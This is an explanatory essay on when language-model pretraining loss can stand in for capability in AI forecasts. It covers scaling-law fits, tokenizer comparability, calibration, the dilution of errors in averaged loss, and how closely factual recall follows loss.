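# When pretraining loss can stand in for capability in AI forecasts

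## What is pretraining loss, and why do forecasters use it?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token of a text, given everything before it. Tokens are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, which a program called a tokenizer cuts from the text using a fixed vocabulary. In pretraining, the first stage of building the model, the network is trained on a very large body of web pages, books and code. The training procedure repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that the tokens that actually came next get higher probabilities. Pretraining loss is the model's average prediction error on text like its training text. The lower the probability the model gives to the actual next token, the higher the loss.

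Take the sentence "The kettle is boiling." A tokenizer might cut it into five tokens, counting the full stop. Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 1 in 20 as an opening word, "kettle" 1 in 2,000 after that, "is" 1 in 4, "boiling" 1 in 5 and the full stop 1 in 2. The surprise at a token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, in units called nats, which comes to 3.0, 7.6, 1.4, 1.6 and 0.7. The sum is 14.3 nats. The average over the five tokens, about 2.86, is the model's cross-entropy loss on the sentence. For a text of T tokens the general formula is

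L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token i | all tokens before i).

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the two carry the same information. Here it is 17.4, which means the model is about as uncertain as if it had to pick evenly among 17 tokens at every step. A model that put probability 1 on every word that came next would have a perplexity of 1, and a model that spread its probability evenly would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size (University of Washington lecture slides, 2023). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an even spread gives a loss of 10.8 nats.

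No model reaches a perplexity of 1 on real text, because the preceding words rarely determine the next one. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023), a forecast of transformative AI based on loss, expresses cross-entropy in the standard way, as the sum of the entropy of the text itself and the divergence between the true distribution of continuations and the model's. Training can reduce only the divergence.

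Loss also depends on which text it is averaged over. Training loss is measured on the text the model is learning from, and a model that sees the same pages many times can lower it by memorising them. Researchers therefore usually set some text aside to measure loss on. The validation set in *Byte Language Models* (2026), for example, has 18,523 documents from sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit and collections of books and code. The distinction matters less when a model sees each page only once, because every page is then new to it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues relied on this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) when they used smoothed training loss to estimate test loss. Their largest run departed slightly from this condition because it went through its Wikipedia text 3.4 times, but Wikipedia made up only 1% of the mix.

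### Which losses can be compared

The loss is an average per token, so it depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. Suppose a different tokenizer splits "kettle" in two and the model gives the whole sentence the same probability as before. The total surprise is still 14.3 nats, but it is now averaged over six tokens instead of five, so the loss drops from 2.86 to 2.38 without any better prediction. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) gives an extreme case. Text in a script that a model has never seen breaks down into single bytes, which greatly increases the token count and makes the perplexity artificially low for a language the model does not know.

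The usual remedy is to divide the total surprise by the number of bytes in the text, which does not depend on the tokenizer. The kettle sentence has 22 bytes and scores 0.94 bits per byte with either tokenization. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) treats this measure as directly comparable across tokenizers. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) dispute that in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, arguing that models that have learned nothing should all score the same. An untrained model's per-token loss is roughly the logarithm of its vocabulary size, so models with smaller vocabularies score better. Untrained models also score differently in bits per byte. On English web text, the best score among them came from a model with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens.

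Schaeffer and Koyejo also compared 85 versions of one network, trained on the same documents with different tokenizers. Bits per byte on a benchmark's text correlated only weakly with the benchmark score. The strongest correlation was −0.30, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Noise explains some of that weakness, because scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much across tokenizers as between repeated runs. Still, a small gap in bits per byte between two models with different tokenizers is poor evidence about which one is better.

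Changing the test text causes a different problem. Boilerplate and computer code are more predictable than poetry, so their entropy is lower and any competent model has a lower loss on them. If one model scores 1.9 on its developer's private test set and a second scores 2.1 on another developer's, the gap reflects both the difficulty of the texts and the quality of the models, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributes.

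### The Chinchilla formula

When the data and tokenizer are fixed, the loss falls in a very regular way as models grow. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) set the pattern for later work by fitting the loss as a power of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, with an exponent of about 0.05. On that fit, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. Under a pure power law, the loss would eventually approach zero, which is impossible on real text. The 2020 paper also warns that its equations contradict one another far beyond the sizes it covered.

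Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula with a floor:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which according to the fit remains at any scale, and they identify it with the entropy of natural text. The other two terms make up the reducible loss. A/N^a is the loss added by the network's limited size, even when it is perfectly trained, and B/D^b is the loss added by a finite amount of training on a finite sample of text. Their published constants from 2022 are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. The formula is named after Chinchilla, the model they built to test their findings, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

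For a model of that size, the parameter term is 0.083, the data term is 0.163, and the loss is about 1.94 nats. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a tenfold increase, split evenly, multiplies both N and D by 3.16. The formula then gives a loss of about 1.86 nats. The drop of 0.07 nats is less than 4% of the total loss but 29% of the reducible part, which is the only part that can be improved. Because the exponents are small, halving the parameter term takes a model nearly 8 times as large, and halving the data term takes about 12 times as much text.

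The constants are less reliable than their wide use suggests. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 245 of the original data points from a published figure and refitted the same formula. They found that the optimiser in the 2022 fit had stopped too early, and that rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 had biased the data term by about 13% at a typical dataset size. Their refit has E = 1.82, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366.

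| Constants | Parameters, tokens | E | Size term | Data term | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 221 billion, 4.4 trillion | 1.690 | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.86 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 221 billion, 4.4 trillion | 1.817 | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.92 |

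The two fits give nearly the same loss for the 70-billion-parameter model, but the reducible part is 0.25 nats with the 2022 constants and 0.16 with the refit. Researchers infer irreducible loss from the fitted curve rather than measuring it, so the estimate changes with the fit. The constants are also specific to one dataset. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) points out that, for the same compute budget, the Chinchilla work's estimate of the best model size is 40 billion parameters when fitted on one collection of web text and 73 billion when fitted on another. The fitting methods also differed, so the data may not explain the whole gap.

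### From compute to ability

Few people outside a laboratory care about pretraining loss itself, which is measured in nats. Forecasters who use it therefore have to predict loss from compute, then the score on some task from loss, and then what the model can do in practice from that score.

The scaling law links compute to loss, and this is the best tested of the three links. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known success. Shortly after training began, and without using any partial results, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training set. It based the prediction on models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the prediction was very close. However, this is one run, and the account comes from the company that trained the model.

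A forecaster needs a second fitted curve to predict a task score from loss. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) explains that if the score can be predicted from loss, and loss from compute, then a forecaster can estimate the compute needed for a given score. It also cautions that past trends need not hold for larger models.

There is usually no formula for converting a model's test score into its ability in practical use. A model may answer exam questions about contract law and still be of little help with a contract. Developers also train a model further after pretraining to turn it into a product, and pretraining loss is measured before those changes. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, remark that loss is hard to translate into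 the things society wants to know about, such as effects on labour or potential harms. A forecast about jobs can therefore be badly wrong even when it starts from an accurate forecast of loss.

Forecasters use pretraining loss partly because it changes smoothly. Every token of the held-out text contributes a graded value, so a slightly better model gets a slightly lower loss, whereas an exam answer is marked either right or wrong. Loss also shows progress before benchmarks do. A model that knows nothing scores about 25% on a four-option exam, and so does one that knows very little. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* found tasks on which scores began to rise only after the loss had fallen below a threshold. Until then, a forecaster who watched only those scores would have had no trend to extrapolate.

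Loss also takes little compute to study, because even very small models have a usable loss. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found scaling laws in models with as few as 4 million parameters, which train in under an hour on a single graphics processor. If data grows in step with model size, compute grows with the square of the size, and by their count one run at a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million. But small models are very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, so small experiments can mislead a forecaster who doesn't try enough combinations of settings. When Lourie and colleagues tried only 4 combinations at each size, no scaling law was visible, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one.

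### Ranking, reading off, extrapolating

People use loss as a stand-in for capability in three ways, some of which require more assumptions than others.

Ranking two models requires the weakest assumption about how loss relates to ability. A researcher can train two network designs on the same data and prefer the one with the lower loss, as long as lower loss goes with greater ability when the data stays the same. The size of the difference in ability doesn't matter. Lourie and colleagues defend this use, arguing that a design that reaches every level of loss with less compute also reaches every level of ability with less compute, whatever those abilities turn out to be. They exclude comparisons between different training datasets.

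Estimating a new model's score from its loss also requires a stable curve relating loss to score, with known models on both sides of the new one. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) provides some evidence for such a curve. When task results were plotted against validation loss, models trained on many repetitions of a text fell on the same curve as models trained on paraphrases of it. The paper concludes that validation loss is sufficient to determine capability regardless of training settings. That is a broad claim to base on experiments with models of at most 600 million parameters.

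Extrapolating beyond the fitted range requires all of this, and the curves must also keep their shape where nobody has checked. For loss alone, extrapolations have been fairly accurate over moderate distances. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) tests this on the Chinchilla data by fitting curves to 221 runs of up to 4 billion parameters and predicting the loss of the larger runs. A power law missed by 1.34% on average and a more flexible surface by 0.79%. At a loss of 1.94, an error of 1.34% is 0.026 nats, more than a third of the reduction expected from ten times the compute under the 2022 constants. Errors also grow with distance. When *Skaling* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on one large collection of runs, the error was roughly three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it.

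Curves that agree near the data can diverge when extrapolated, as the two Chinchilla fits show. With the 2022 constants, reaching a loss of 1.80 takes roughly 220 times Chinchilla's compute, while the 2024 constants put the floor at 1.82, so no amount of compute is enough. The standard error on that floor is 0.03, however, so the refit does not rule out 1.80. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured the same effect on four sets of training runs from the literature. They searched for curves that matched the data at least as well as the standard fitting procedure's result and compared their predictions at 300 times the largest training compute. The compute needed for a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Some of that spread comes from poor optimisation, which better software can fix, but not all of it does. On synthetic data, two curves whose fitting error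 was within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75.

Extrapolating far beyond the trained sizes can even change which of two designs looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put a network's normalization layers, which keep its internal values in a workable range. Placing them before each block worked better at the sizes they trained. The other placement eventually overtook it when they extrapolated with a separate irreducible loss for each design, but not when they made both designs share one. They could not tell from their data which assumption was right, and they favored the design that did better at the sizes they trained.

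## Can a model's loss fall without its answers becoming more accurate?

Yes, because loss depends on a model's confidence as well as its answers, while accuracy depends only on how often its top answer is right. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 90 right, and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.60. Its loss on the correct answers, averaged over all 100 questions, is 0.55 nats. If more training raises that probability to 0.90 without changing any answers, the loss drops to 0.33 nats and accuracy stays at 90%.

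Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, work out when this can mislead someone who is choosing between models. They take a test with two options per question and assume that the model gives its chosen answer the same probability, c, every time. If the model is right on a share a of the questions, then

loss = −a ln(c) − (1 − a) ln(1 − c).

The first term comes from the questions the model got right, where the correct option had probability c, and the second from those it got wrong, where the correct option had probability 1 − c. Raising c from 0.70 to 0.95 lowers the loss by 0.31 nats on each right answer but raises it by 1.79 nats on each wrong one.

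| Accuracy | Confidence | Loss (nats) | Loss if confidence equalled accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The model with 75% accuracy has a worse loss than the model with 70% because it is overconfident. Its confidence is 0.95, but it is wrong on a quarter of the questions, and each error has a loss of 3.0 nats. Underconfidence can also reverse the ranking. The model with 90% accuracy has a worse loss than the one with 85% because it gives its right answers so little probability.

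The formula also gives the accuracy at which a more confident model breaks even. At a confidence of 0.95, a model has to get 81% of the questions right to match the loss of the model with 70% accuracy and 0.70 confidence. At a confidence of exactly 1, a single error makes the loss infinite. The break-even point can also lie below the starting accuracy. If the model with 90% accuracy raised its confidence from 0.60 to 0.85, its accuracy could drop to 78% without increasing its loss. Veličković and colleagues call the regions where this can happen "unjustified free lunch" zones.

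### What calibration repairs

A good objection to these examples is that they depend on miscalibrated models. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives a probability of 70% are right 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level of confidence. In the two-choice setting this means c = a, so the formula becomes −a ln(a) − (1 − a) ln(1 − a). This loss is 0.69 nats at an accuracy of one half and falls steadily to zero as accuracy approaches 1. Above one half, a calibrated model with higher accuracy therefore always has a lower loss. In the last column of the table, where confidence matches accuracy, the four losses give the same ranking as the four accuracies.

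For any given accuracy, the calibrated confidence, c = a, also gives the lowest loss. Miscalibration raises the loss of each of the two miscalibrated models in the table 0.23 nats above that minimum. This is about three times the 0.07 nats by which ten times the compute lowers loss on ordinary text under the 2022 Chinchilla constants.

The reply is incomplete because it still assumes that a model is equally confident about every question, and real models are surer of some answers than of others. Suppose that, on questions with two options, one model gives every answer a probability of 0.75 and is right 75% of the time. A second model gives its answers a probability of 0.99 on half the questions and 0.50 on the rest, and is right on 99% and 50% of them respectively. Both models are perfectly calibrated. The second is slightly less accurate, at 74.5%, but its loss is 0.37 nats and the first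 model's is 0.56, because the second separates the questions it can answer from the ones it is guessing at. Calibration therefore removes the worst reversals, but loss and accuracy can still disagree. With more than two options, the loss also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong answers.

### How well calibrated are base models?

The most extensive recent evidence comes from *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), in which Apple researchers ran over 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The evaluations used two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. The researchers sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They took the share of responses in the largest group as the model's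 confidence and checked how often that group's answer was right.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. Calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. This helps forecasters, who usually fit curves to small models and extrapolate to large ones. If calibration changed with size, part of any trend in loss would reflect a change in the models' confidence rather than in what they can answer.

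Nakkiran and colleagues also explain why a model that learns only to predict text should end up calibrated. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of two-choice questions and gets 60% of them right. Lowering its confidence to 60% would cut its loss on those questions from 0.70 to 0.67 nats without any new knowledge. Training that minimises loss should capture such an easy gain. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no gains of this kind remain. They assume that pretraining removes these gains, and support that assumption with partial proofs and experiments.

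The explanation applies only if the model can anticipate, before it writes the first word, how its answers will be distributed. This is plausible for a question such as the capital of France, but much less so for a mathematics problem that the model solves step by step, and the calibration of base models broke down on such problems. On GSM8K they were underconfident. The most common of the 50 answers was nearly always right, even though many of the responses gave a different answer. The argument also concerns questions that resemble the training text, and training pushes a model to match that text, including any false beliefs in it.

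A calibrated model may still be poor at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, and *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) measures that ability directly. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues used checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from the pretraining of three open models with 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters. They treated the probability of each model's top answer as its confidence. On trivia questions, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 87 to 90% of the time.

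Wang and colleagues found a weaker result when they looked only at questions that one checkpoint answered correctly and another did not. With improvements and setbacks weighted equally, the correct answer had the higher confidence in roughly 63 to 68% of these cases. Much of a model's confidence therefore seems to reflect how hard a question is for models in general. When the researchers paired a later checkpoint's answers with an earlier checkpoint's confidence on one of the trivia sets, right answers still ranked above wrong ones about 83 to 85% of the time. This is a reason for caution in using loss to follow changes in a model's knowledge during training, because confidence tracks those changes less well than it tracks difficulty.

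Calibration also tends to get worse after pretraining. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model and found that the base model and a version fine-tuned on example responses were better calibrated than a version trained further on preferences between responses. *SupportCal* (2026) finds that base models are generally better calibrated than their post-trained counterparts on medical exam questions, and *BaseCal* (2026) describes systematic overconfidence after post-training. The argument from calibration is therefore much stronger for the base models whose loss forecasters extrapolate than for the products that developers build from them.

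### When confidence outgrows accuracy

Veličković and colleagues looked for the failure in practice using the parity task, in which a model reads a string of zeros and ones and outputs whether the number of ones is odd. They trained a transformer, the network design behind most current language models, on strings of up to 16 bits. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps over 5,000 training steps and compared each checkpoint's loss with its score on strings not used in training.

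On strings of familiar length, the correlation between loss and score was −0.94, so checkpoints with a lower loss almost always scored better. On 128-bit strings the correlation was positive, so a higher loss tended to go with a better score. The checkpoint that scored best on the 128-bit strings had one of the worst losses on them. It was also among the most confident, as the two-choice formula would suggest, so it made fewer errors but each one added a lot to its loss.

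The −0.94 correlation should be given somewhat less weight because all the checkpoints come from one training run, and two quantities that both improve during training will correlate strongly even if neither is a precise guide to the other. Veličković and colleagues also picked a task that was likely to cause problems, since transformers are known to have difficulty applying the simple rule for parity to strings longer than those they trained on. Still, the difference between the 16-bit and 128-bit results is informative. Pretraining loss on held-out text is more like the 16-bit test, so forecasters run a greater risk of being misled when they use it to predict performance on tasks that look quite different from the training text.

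Overconfidence can also develop on ordinary text if a model is trained on the same text too many times. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model for 64 passes over 1.5 billion tokens. The validation loss eventually started to rise, which is the usual sign that a model is memorising its training text, but scores on multiple-choice benchmarks kept improving.

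To find out why, Ni and colleagues tracked the loss separately on the correct option and on the wrong ones. After the turning point, the correct and wrong options all became less probable, but the gap between them kept widening. A model picks the right option if that option is more probable than the others, however improbable they all are, so a wider gap means more right answers. They suggest that repetition made the model overconfident about certain stretches of text, which raised its loss wherever it was wrong. They offer this as a plausible explanation but did not test it separately.

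In these runs, validation loss fell and then rose, passing through the same value twice, and the model was more accurate the second time. This is a counterexample to the broad claim in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* that validation loss determines capability. But these models trained for 64 passes over the same data, and a model that sees most of its data only once, as Chinchilla did, has far less opportunity to memorise it.

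### One wrong bit in a long string

Even where confidence is appropriate, averaging loss over many tokens can hide an error. Veličković and colleagues show this with a task in which a model reads a string of bits, followed by a stop symbol, and has to copy the string. They prove that if a model can copy some string correctly and confidently at every length, then beyond a certain length there must be another string that it copies wrongly, even though its average loss is almost as low.

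The proof starts with a long string that the model copies correctly. One bit of the string is then flipped. In the type of transformer that the proof covers, this hardly changes the model's output probabilities, so the model writes out the original string again and gets the flipped bit wrong. That bit adds only a limited amount to the total surprise, so its contribution to the average approaches zero as the string gets longer.

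Suppose, for illustration, that the model gives a probability of 0.999 to every bit it writes. On a string of 1,000 bits that it copies correctly, the loss is 0.001 nats per bit. One wrong bit adds about 6.9 nats to the total, which raises the average to 0.008. On a string of 100,000 bits, the average is 0.00100 for a correct copy and 0.00107 for a copy with one wrong bit, so the error barely changes the loss. Veličković and colleagues show that the gradient, the signal that training uses to adjust the parameters, also shrinks towards zero when the copy is wrong.

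The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The model is a transformer with "compact" position embeddings. These are the part of the network that encodes where each token stands, and most methods in common use qualify.
- The model always writes its most probable bit. With random sampling, the conclusion holds only if the model is so confident that a chance slip anywhere in the string is unlikely.
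- The string is long enough for one flipped bit to have little effect. The required length depends on the model, and the proof gives no figure for any real one.

The averages in the proof also differ slightly from pretraining loss, because the model bases each prediction on its own earlier output rather than on the true text.

Veličković and colleagues tested the idea on a small transformer trained to copy up to 16 bits and on Gemma 3 4B, a general language model from Google with 4 billion parameters. They compared strings of all 0s with strings of 0s that ended in a 1. As the strings got longer, the average losses on the two kinds converged, while the probability of copying the final 1 correctly collapsed. The Gemma results were noisy, partly because the model sometimes predicted a line break or the end of its turn too early. Their overall trends still matched the theory, but they come from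 a single model and a highly artificial pair of strings.

### Is averaging the problem, or likelihood itself?

Similar dilution occurs in ordinary long documents. In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) note that perplexity on long texts had almost no correlation with scores on LongBench, a set of tasks that require a model to use long texts. They argue that the cause is averaging over too many tokens that have nothing to do with this ability, rather than a flaw in likelihood-based measures themselves.

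The first test used a task in which the model has to find a number on a named line of a long document. Most of the answer sentence repeats the wording of the question, so the model only has to look up the number in the document. In two models, tested with documents of various lengths, perplexity on the number correlated strongly with accuracy, while perplexity on the other tokens showed almost no correlation.

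Ordinary text has no labeled answers, so Fang and colleagues devised a way to identify its key tokens. A strong reference model computes the probability of each token twice, once with the whole preceding text and once with only a short stretch of it. A token counts as key if the long context makes it much more probable and the reference model predicts it reasonably well. In a collection of government reports, the long context raised the log probability of fewer than 10% of the tokens by more than 2 nats, making them more than seven times as probable. Perplexity on the key tokens alone, which they call LongPPL, had a correlation of −0.96 with LongBench scores.

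The share of key tokens depends on which context counts as distant. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) uses documents from the same collection but treats the nearest 4,096 tokens as local context, so key tokens make up only 1.42% of the total. At that share, lowering the loss on every key token by one nat, which would be a very large gain in ability, lowers the average loss by 0.014 nats. A slight improvement in predicting all the other tokens would lower it by the same amount.

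Evidence from larger models supports Fang and colleagues. In *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues trained 26 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same data, then extended them all to longer texts in the same way. The models' scores on HELMET, a long-context benchmark, ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. Loss at the end of pretraining accounted for only 29% of the variation in those scores, and loss at the end of the extension for 6%, while LongPPL correlated closely with the benchmarks. The models had very similar results before the extension, so their ordinary losses varied little, but a forecaster relying on those losses would still have missed the differences in long-context performance.

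LongPPL is still a likelihood measure. It uses the same logarithm as ordinary perplexity and changes only which tokens are averaged, so if likelihood itself were the main problem, LongPPL should have failed too. Veličković and colleagues accept that averaging causes problems, and they note that their copying proof depends mostly on it and may not apply to LongPPL. Their case against likelihood itself rests on the two-choice formula and the parity experiment. In that experiment, every scored output is a parity prediction, so filler tokens cannot explain why loss did not track the score.

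The averaging problem affects any ability that depends on a small share of the tokens, even in a perfectly calibrated model. The likelihood problem arises only when models' confidence is wrong, or at least varies across questions differently from one model to the next. The calibration results suggest that base models are rarely badly miscalibrated when they answer familiar kinds of questions directly. Averaging is probably the more frequent source of error for a forecaster who extrapolates the loss of base models on held-out text. Miscalibration becomes the greater worry with heavily repeated data, unfamiliar tasks or post-trained models.

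The results from the toy tasks apply only partly to large models. The two-choice arithmetic holds for a model of any size, but it does not show how often real models fall into the misleading regions. The copying proof covers most current designs, but it does not give the required length, so a forecaster cannot tell whether the effect matters at the text lengths people use. The parity result comes from one small training task, tested at eight times the longest length in training, and gives no estimate of how often the ranking would reverse among large models on realistic tests. The experiments by Ni and colleagues and by Bertsch and colleagues are better guides to large models because they used real text and models of at least a billion parameters.

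Choosing which tokens to score also helps only if the choice suits the task. Ordinary perplexity correlates well with performance on short texts but much more weakly on long ones, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025). *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) tested LongPPL outside its intended setting, to compare ways of writing out reasoning steps in fairly short responses. With Gemma 3 4B, two versions of LongPPL reached rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, while ordinary perplexity reached 0.82.

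## How closely does knowledge of facts follow the loss?

Knowledge of facts follows the loss only loosely. Larger models trained on more text have a lower loss and recall more facts, so the two improve together on average. But a forecaster who knows only the loss can be badly wrong about how many facts a model knows, for three reasons. Few tokens in ordinary text depend on knowing a fact, so facts have little effect on the average loss. Most facts appear rarely in the training text, and models learn rare facts much later than common ones. Some of the training text is false, and a model that predicts that text well will reproduce the falsehoods.

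### How much of the loss comes from facts

Suppose, as an invented example, that 0.5% of the tokens in a test text depend on rare facts, such as the year a small museum opened, and that a model's average loss on those tokens is 6 nats. At 6 nats, the right token has a probability of about 1 in 400. These tokens contribute 0.005 × 6 = 0.03 nats to the total loss. If more training halves their loss to 3 nats, the total falls by 0.015 nats. Under the 2022 Chinchilla constants, ten times the compute lowers the total by 0.07 nats, nearly five times as much.

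Even learning every one of these facts perfectly would lower a model's loss by only 0.03 nats, barely more than the typical error of 0.026 nats from extrapolating the Chinchilla runs with a power law.

The true share of tokens that carry facts depends on what counts as a fact. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for studying what models learn about entities such as people and places, gives some idea of how rarely text mentions each one. Its training data has 3.6 billion tokens, with 400 million mentions of more than 7 million entities. That is at most 57 mentions per entity on average, and many of these only repeat a name or refer back to it. Any single fact about an entity will usually appear far less often than the entity itself.

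Average loss can also fall while the loss on some tokens rises. *Rho-1* (2024) tracked about 320,000 validation tokens while a 1-billion-parameter model trained on a further 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text. Loss increased on 12% of the validation tokens. The experiment used mathematical text, so it does not show how often this happens with facts.

### Storage and repetition

The number of facts a model can hold depends on its size and on how often each fact comes up during training. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured this in *Physics of Language Models* by training models on biographies of invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. The place of work followed from the employer, but the other details were random, so a model could learn them only from the text.

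The information in a random fact can be measured in bits. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, so specifying one takes about 16 bits. By the same arithmetic, a person's six attributes together take about 47 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li calculated how many bits a model must have stored to predict the biographies as well as it did, then divided that by its number of parameters.

Models across a wide range of sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it had appeared 100 times. The wording can differ each time, so a well-known fact may appear thousands of times in one pass through a large collection of text. At the higher rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, enough for the attributes of roughly 300 million invented people. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 14 billion bits is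 more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

Models can store far fewer useful facts when their training text also contains a lot of useless material. With seven junk tokens for every useful one, models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge when each fact appeared 100 times. When each fact appeared 1,000 times, the reduction was only a factor of 1.3. Marking the useful text with a special token, much as a website's name might mark its pages, cut the reduction at 100 appearances from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The number of facts a model of a given size stores therefore depends heavily on the composition of its training data, so a curve fitted on one dataset is a poor guide to the facts a model will learn from another.

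Allen-Zhu and Li also warn that better perplexity doesn't always mean more knowledge, because a model may improve by predicting simpler text better or by reasoning better. They found an example in the gated MLP, a component of many open models. It made no difference to how much knowledge models stored from facts that appeared 1,000 times in training, but models with it stored 1.3 times less from facts that appeared 100 times.

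In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) compared loss and factual recall directly. They trained the same small networks with 16-bit arithmetic and with simulated 4-bit arithmetic, which introduces larger rounding errors. The training text included biographies of invented people, each of whom appeared between 1 and 256 times.

When the models trained only on biographies, their final losses differed by less than 1%, but the 4-bit models needed 1.32 times as many appearances of a fact as the 16-bit models to reach the same recall. With biographies mixed into web text, the losses differed by about 2% and the factor was 1.52. Some of the extra repetition was due to the 4-bit models' slightly worse loss. At equal loss, the factors were 1.25 and 1.22, so a model could match another's loss and still need about a fifth more repetition to learn a fact. The web-text figure may be too low,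 because the 16-bit model reached the matching loss before it had finished training.

Lu and Zhang explain why this hardly affects the loss. They divided the people into nine equal groups, which appeared 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 times. The four rarest groups made up 44% of the people but only 3% of the fact tokens, while the most common group alone accounted for half. Models learn the common facts early, and the loss on those facts barely changes afterward, so learning the rare ones late has little effect on the average loss.

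A developer who checks only the loss can also overestimate how well a repair has worked. An improved 4-bit training method closed 60% of the gap in loss on the biographies but only 42% of the gap in the number of appearances needed to learn a fact. These results come from models of about 100 million parameters or fewer. In the web-text runs, Lu and Zhang measured loss on pages that contained no biographies, so that loss could reflect the facts only indirectly. The models in those runs rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer.

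### Recall in full-sized models

*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) tests recall in much larger models. It asks each of 38 models, counting some variants separately, for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from broad to narrow. OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly works, listed 8.6 million works on energy but only 32 on preventing school dropout in rural areas.

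The models produced 8,913 references. An automated service searched for each one and compared its title, authors, year, place of publication and identifier with the records it found. Each reference got a score, which was lower if the records contradicted its details. The researchers multiplied this score by a rating of the reference's relevance to the topic to get a quality score between 0 and 1.

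They then fitted a formula to the results of 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a proxy for how often the topic appears in the training text. The sigmoid σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, so quality changes fastest in the middle and slowly near the bottom and top. The table shows the formula's predictions for three of the topics.

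| Parameters | Climate change (1.2 million works) | Malaria prevention (13,463 works) | Rural school dropout prevention (32 works) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

Smith and colleagues motivate the formula with an account of how models store facts. In this account, a network represents more concepts than it has separate directions to store them in, so the concepts overlap and interfere. Frequent concepts leave a stronger signal, and larger models have less interference. The researchers assume several of the steps between this account and the formula, so a good fit does not show that the account is right.

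Model size and topic frequency together explain 60% of the variation in quality across the 16 models and 24 topics. Size accounts for 42 percentage points and frequency adds 18. Within individual model families, the explained share rises to 74–94%, but each of those fits uses only three to six models. The family fits also appear to relate size to each model's average score, which removes the variation between topics, so their percentages are not strictly comparable with the 60%.

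Much of the rest must come from differences in training. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 0.32, while a Qwen3 model of the same size scored 0.05. Two versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters scored 0.61 and 0.45.

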